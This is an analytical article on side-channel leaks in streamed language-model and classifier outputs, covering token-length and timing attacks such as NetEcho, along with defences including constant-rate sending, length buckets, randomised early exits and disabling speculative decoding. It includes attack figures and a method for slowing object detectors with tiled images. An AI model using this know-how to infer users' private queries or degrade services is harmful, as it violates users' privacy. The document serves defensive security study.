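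OpenAI's API usually put two tokens in each message, so an observer learned only their combined length. The chatbot split them up again, which exposed each token's length. With 100 legal topics instead of ten, the attack was right 80 percent of the time on the API and 92 percent on the chatbot.

The loss of protection was much larger when *NetEcho* tried to reconstruct the text of an answer. For legal answers, similar recordings from the attacker's collection had an average similarity of 0.42 to the victim's text, on a character-by-character scale where 1 means identical. The attack raised this to 0.49 on the API and 0.86 on the chatbot. Merely pairing tokens thus did a great deal to stop reconstruction, but much less to hide the topic. (*NetEcho*'s headline success rate of 95 percent is less informative, because it counts any reconstruction with an average similarity above 0.5.)

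The API figures may not describe OpenAI's current padding. *NetEcho*, which appeared in October 2025, says that only Cloudflare padded its API as far as the researchers knew, although OpenAI had introduced the obfuscation field in August. The researchers also rebuilt their training and test traces from the plain text of the API's replies, which would leave out any padding. The problem with chatbots remains, because the obfuscation field can't protect traffic between the application and the user if the application discards it.

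*NetEcho* examined seven kinds of deployment and considered only one kind fully defended, the chat websites run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These sites combined batching with padding, so an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. *NetEcho* did not attack these sites, so it did not test how well their defenses work.

Application developers could add padding themselves, but common web frameworks didn't support it when *NetEcho* surveyed them. *NetEcho* warns that non-standard fields can break existing software, while Cloudflare reports that its extra field required no changes. A developer can also turn off OpenAI's padding, by accident or on purpose. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* suggests turning it off to save bandwidth if the developer trusts the network between the application and OpenAI. That advice is reasonable for two servers on a private link,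 but it doesn't cover the connection from the application to the user.

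## What would constant-time inference protect, and what would it cost?

Cryptographic programmers prevent timing leaks by writing code that does the same work for every secret. An operator could apply the same rule to a language model by running every layer for every token and turning off speculative decoding. Alternatively, the operator can leave the computation unchanged, hold finished text, and release it on a regular schedule.

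Sending output at a regular rate hides the pace of computation from someone on the network, but not from a cloud operator or co-tenant who can observe the machine. GATEBLEED, for example, can detect an early exit even when both paths take equally long. Constant-time computation also protects against these attackers, as long as every input runs the same operations, but it gives up the whole speedup. With regular output, the processor still finishes easy text early and can start on another customer's request. Neither approach hides the length of an answer.

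### One message per tick

Carlini and Nasr propose constant-rate sending, in which the server sends exactly one message every $1/r$ seconds, where $r$ is the chosen rate. It works as follows:

1. When the model finishes an iteration, the server puts the new tokens in a queue.
2. At each tick of a clock, the server sends the token at the front of the queue.
3. If the queue is empty, the server sends an empty message, which the user's software ignores.
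4. If several tokens are waiting, the server sends one and keeps the rest for later ticks.

The server also has to pad every message to the same size. Otherwise, an observer could pick out the empty messages and estimate the length of each token.

The table shows what happens when three iterations of 50 milliseconds yield five tokens, then one, then two.

| Iteration ends | New tokens | Messages with a 10 ms tick | Messages with a 20 ms tick |
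|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 5 | Text at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 ms | Text at 50, 70, 90, 110 and 130 ms |
| 100 ms | 1 | Text at 100 ms, then four empty messages | Text at 150 ms |
| 150 ms | 2 | Text at 150 and 160 ms | Text at 170 and 190 ms |

With either clock, the observer sees equal messages at equal intervals. The faster clock sends 12 messages for eight tokens, which adds 50 percent to the traffic. The slower clock sends no empty messages, but the last token arrives 30 milliseconds later.

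### The price of a fast or slow clock

Carlini and Nasr estimated the added delay and traffic for GPT-4o. Sending a message every 10 milliseconds adds almost no delay but increases traffic by 50 to 300 percent. Sending one every 80 milliseconds adds 4 to 13 milliseconds of delay per token but increases traffic by less than 10 percent, because at least 90 percent of the messages carry text. They argue that constant-rate sending suits language models better than web browsing because the fastest and slowest model responses differ relatively little in timing. In web browsing, they say, such defences add a lot of overhead and are often ineffective.

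The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. An overhead of 50 to 300 percent with a 10-millisecond tick implies that new text was ready every 15 to 40 milliseconds on average. If each tick released only one token, an 80-millisecond tick would add 40 to 65 milliseconds of delay per token, and a 300-token answer would take 24 seconds instead of 4.5 to 12. Keeping the delay much smaller would require messages that hold several tokens, and every message would then have to be as large as the fullest one, which would use more bandwidth.

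Sending messages on a fast, fixed schedule takes little bandwidth for one user. At 300 bytes per message, 100 messages per second use 30 kilobytes per second. A million simultaneous answers would use 30 gigabytes per second, much of it for empty messages.

The choice of clock also determines what an observer can learn from the total duration. For example, a speculative decoder might need 3.7 seconds to generate a 300-token answer that is easy to draft and 7.7 seconds for a hard one of the same length. With a 10-millisecond tick, the server sends about 370 messages for the first and 770 for the second, so an observer can still tell them apart. With a 30-millisecond tick, both take 9 seconds and 300 messages. This hides the effect of speculation but reveals the exact number of tokens, and both users wait longer than without the defence. The operator still benefits from speculation, because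 the processor finishes the easy answer after 3.7 seconds.

Carlini and Nasr write that sending output at a constant rate would stop their attacks completely. That should hold for attacks that rely on the gaps between tokens, such as their two-prompt test, in which every answer had the same 150-token limit. It may not hold when answers end at different times.

### When the answer starts

If the clock starts with the first token, the observer can still measure the delay before that token. That delay can reveal a match in a shared prompt cache or a long stretch of hidden reasoning.

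The defence that Yan and Zhang designed for prompt caches delays the whole stream so that the first token leaves at a target time. If the target is 2 seconds and the first token is ready after 0.5, every token leaves 1.5 seconds late. If only the first token were held back, the tokens behind it would pile up and arrive in a burst that reveals the delay. An answer that isn't ready to start within 2 seconds can still be distinguished from the others.

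The server could instead start sending messages at a fixed interval as soon as the request arrives, leaving them empty until there is text. For a reasoning model that thinks for 100 seconds, sending one every 10 milliseconds would take 10,000 empty messages, or 3 megabytes at 300 bytes each. The observer could no longer tell thinking from writing but would still see how long the two took together.

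### Padding the length

To hide when an answer ends, the server has to keep sending after the text runs out. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much this would slow a translation service if every language had to look like the one with the longest output. With the Tower model, Korean needs about twice as many tokens as other languages, and matching it would make responses take 93 percent longer on average. With MBart50 and M2M100, whose token counts vary less between languages, responses would take about 13 percent longer on average.

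The service would also have to pad the size of the text, because the attack uses both measures. On average, this would add 67 percent to the bandwidth for Tower, to match Russian, and 108 percent for the other two models, which need the least extra time, to match Hindi. These estimates use average lengths, and Zhang and colleagues report no attack on padded translations. A tokenizer that used similar numbers of tokens for all languages would address the cause, but changing the tokenizer usually means retraining the model from scratch.

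A general chatbot can't pad every answer to the maximum length. With a 4,096-token limit, a 300-token answer would become almost 14 times as long. The chatbot can add less padding by rounding each length up to one of a few sizes, or buckets, such as 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The 300-token answer then grows to 512 tokens. If lengths are spread evenly within each bucket above the smallest, the padding adds a third to the traffic on average.

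An exact length between 1 and 4,096 can reveal up to 12 bits. With seven buckets, the limit is

$$\log_2 7 \approx 2.8 \text{ bits}$$

per response. The true figure is lower if some sizes are more common than others. If the seven buckets held 5, 10, 25, 35, 15, 7 and 3 percent of answers, for instance, it would be at most 2.4 bits.

The limit applies only if the duration doesn't reveal anything more. With a fast clock, the number of ticks also depends on how well speculation worked, so the server has to round up the number of ticks instead of the number of tokens. The model doesn't have to generate the padding, and someone reading a streamed answer doesn't have to wait for it. But the user's software must keep the connection open until the padding ends, even if the user closes the window before then.

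Leakage adds up across responses, so four responses could reveal up to 11.2 bits, slightly more than the 10 bits needed to pick one question from 1,000. Real answers would reveal much less, since many questions lead to the same bucket. But a user who asks about one topic every day gives an observer new evidence each time.

Defences that add noise have the same problem. *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) describes NetShaper as using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observation can depend on a secret. In its simplest form, no observation may be more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely under one secret as under another. The worst-case $\varepsilon$ adds up over repeated use. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for one response, an observer can correctly guess which of two equally likely secrets is the real one at most 52.5 percent of the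 time. After 50 responses, the total is 5 and that maximum rises to 99.3 percent.

The same paper cites a re-evaluation of nine traffic defences, most of which failed against attackers who adapted to them. Buckets are safer against such attackers because even the best classifier can't extract more than 2.8 bits from a choice among seven sizes.

### Schedules that can slow down

Rounding response times up to fixed buckets is an old idea in computer security, where researchers also call it quantization (unrelated to the low-precision numbers that speed up models). In a related method called predictive mitigation, the server commits to a schedule, such as one message every 10 milliseconds, and holds back any text that is ready early. Each time it misses a scheduled message, it doubles the interval, to 20 milliseconds, then 40, then 80, and never shortens it again.

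Apart from the answer's length, the observer learns only when the schedule changed. Over 1,000 ticks, up to three changes can happen in about 167 million ways, so the leak is at most about 27 bits. A server that skipped a tick whenever it had no text could leak up to 1,000 bits.

Even 27 bits is far more than an attacker needs to identify a question from a list. An operator could lower the limit by allowing a change only at every hundredth tick and sending empty messages at missed ticks in between. That would leave 176 possible patterns, or 7.5 bits. Both figures are upper limits set by the design, and an attacker would usually learn less.

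### Asking for a fixed length

A developer can also ask the model for answers of equal length, which requires no change to the server. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three of the tasks in which explanations for one category tended to be longer. They changed the instruction "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation" and let the attacker see exact token counts. An attacker guessing at random would be right half the time.

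The attack's success rate fell from 88.2 to 61.9 percent with GPT-4o but rose slightly, from 79.3 to 80.3 percent, with Gemma 2. The solved examples in the prompt still had three sentences for one category and one for the other, and Gemma 2 may have imitated them instead of following the instruction. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the examples for models that don't follow the word count. A developer would still have to measure the lengths again for each new model.

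Rewording prompts can also make it harder to identify which model wrote an answer. When Pouryousef and colleagues did this, their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.2 to 69.5 percent. Random guessing among ten models would be right 10 percent of the time, so most of the leak remained.

### Early exits that all take the same time

An image classifier might have exits at 2, 5 and 9 milliseconds. If 50 percent of images leave at the first exit, 30 percent at the second and 20 percent at the last, the average response takes 4.3 milliseconds. To hide which exit an image took, the server has to hold every answer until 9 milliseconds, so users no longer get faster responses from early exits. The operator still saves computation, unless it also wants to hide the exit from someone on the same machine, in which case every image has to go through all the layers.

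Akinsanya and Brennan found that the RANet cascade took 55.8 seconds to process a test set of mole images with strict thresholds and 37.9 seconds with loose ones. Sending every image through the full cascade would take at least as long as the strict setting, and so at least 47 percent longer than the loose one. However, the loose setting lowered RANet's accuracy from 87.2 to 84.1 percent.

The thresholds are a poor substitute for equal timing. The attack correctly identified 69.9 percent of the moles with the strict setting and 66.2 percent with the loose one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Akinsanya and Brennan planned to study adding random delays and removing revealing layer-skipping patterns, but tested neither in that paper.

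Using the same exit every time is even less attractive for the battery-powered sensor that Kannan and colleagues studied. If the sensor always sent its data to the server, it would lose the energy savings of early exits. If it always stopped at the early exit, its accuracy on the activity data would be about 83 percent, while every adaptive or random rule they tested averaged more than 87 percent.

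### Randomised exits

Kannan and colleagues looked for an exit rule that keeps most of the model's accuracy without revealing its prediction. They first gave each class its own confidence threshold, so that every class exits early equally often. Replacing the single threshold this way lowered the attack's average accuracy from 1.85–1.87 times its accuracy on random exits to 1.12–1.16 times.

This protection can fail when new data differ from the data used to set the thresholds. In a test with handwritten digits from another collection, 75 percent of each digit was supposed to exit early, but 97 percent of ones and 55 percent of sevens did. Even when the rates are equal, the order of exits can still reveal the class. If shirt images exited early, late, late and shoe images exited late, late, early, a third of each class would exit early, but the patterns would differ. Kannan and colleagues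 proved that any rule without randomness has this weakness, and built a sequence of clothing images from which an attacker could infer every prediction.

Their final method adds randomness. Let $\rho$ be the target share of early exits and $\alpha$ the weight given to the network's confidence. The network then leaves early with probability

$$\alpha + \rho(1 - \alpha) \quad \text{or} \quad \rho(1 - \alpha)$$

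depending on whether the class threshold favours an early exit or not. With both parameters at 0.5, these probabilities are 75 and 25 percent. Each time a prediction repeats, the method multiplies $\alpha$ by 0.9, so after ten repeats the probabilities are about 59 and 41 percent. This matters because a run of similar inputs gives an attacker the most evidence. When the prediction changes, $\alpha$ doubles, up to its maximum of 0.5. The method also fixes how many inputs leave early in each window of 5 to 20, which limits how much an attacker can learn from counting.

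The table shows the results on a real sensor, for 500 measurements in 50 blocks.

| Exit rule | Attack accuracy | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 52% | 90.2% |
| One threshold per class | 18% | 89.6% |
| Randomised, guided by confidence | 12% | 89.2% |
| Fully random | 12% | 86.6% |

The difference between 18 and 12 percent is only three blocks, so this test can't show which of the last three rules protects privacy best. In simulations on ten datasets, the attack was only 1.02 times as accurate against the guided method as against random exits. With the guided method, the network was about 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points less accurate than with a single threshold, and the extra energy use was negligible.

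This is a good tradeoff for a sensor, but it doesn't fully protect privacy. The exits didn't differ significantly from random ones in the statistical tests, but a difference could still exist. With the 75 and 25 percent probabilities, one exit can still be three times as likely under one class as under another. Kannan and colleagues' mathematical limit on the leak also weakens as the sequence gets longer.

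### When the worst case takes hours

Constant-time execution is practical only if the slowest case is not much slower than the average, and for object detectors the gap can be very large. Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied the detector YOLOv3 in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*. Its neural network took the same time for every image of a given size, but the time needed to remove duplicate boxes around objects varied. For pictures of single objects, the rank correlation between the number of boxes and the removal time was 0.83.

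The usual algorithm keeps the most confident box, deletes the boxes that overlap it and repeats with the remaining boxes until none are left. An attacker can slow it down by tiling a picture to repeat the same object many times. In one test with 25 copies, the algorithm alone took more than 75 seconds for some images. In the worst case, it can run for many minutes or hours on common hardware. A constant-time version would have to take that long on every image, so it would be useless for real-time video.

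Biton and colleagues discuss other defences but do not build them. Random delays would have to be about as large as the variation they hide, so they would slow inference about as much as making it constant-time. A more efficient algorithm could reduce the variation enough to make delays practical, and some newer detectors avoid the step altogether. An operator could also limit the number of boxes, which would cap the worst-case time, but the detector might then miss objects in a crowd.

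### Switching speculation off for sensitive requests

Regular output has drawbacks even when the worst case is mild. Soleimani and colleagues compared defences that hide streaming leaks to different degrees and found that more secure defences make a service less responsive, use more bandwidth, or both. A service might therefore protect only sensitive requests, for instance by turning off speculative decoding when someone asks about an illness.

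Turning off speculative decoding would slow inference considerably, since DeepMind's Chinchilla took about 1.9 to 2.5 times as long per token without it. It would also leave the leaks from answer length and word length in place.

The choice is probably visible too, because an ordinary decoder produces tokens one at a time at a steady pace, as *NetEcho* describes, rather than in groups. The attack by Soleimani and colleagues already relies on distinguishing single tokens from groups.

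Suppose 5 percent of requests are sensitive, and a filter turns speculation off for 90 percent of those and, by mistake, for 1 percent of the rest. An observer who sees ordinary decoding can be 83 percent sure that the request is sensitive. If the service also turned speculation off for a random 20 percent of other requests, that figure would drop to about 19 percent, but about a fifth of ordinary requests would get slower answers. To reveal nothing, the service would have to turn speculation off equally often for sensitive and ordinary requests, which would defeat the purpose of the filter.

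The choice to turn off speculation is safer if it doesn't depend on the request. A medical chatbot could turn speculation off for everyone. This would tell an observer little, since the server's address may already show which service the person is using. A general chatbot could offer a setting that turns speculation off for all of a user's conversations. An observer would then learn that the user is cautious, but not which conversations are sensitive.
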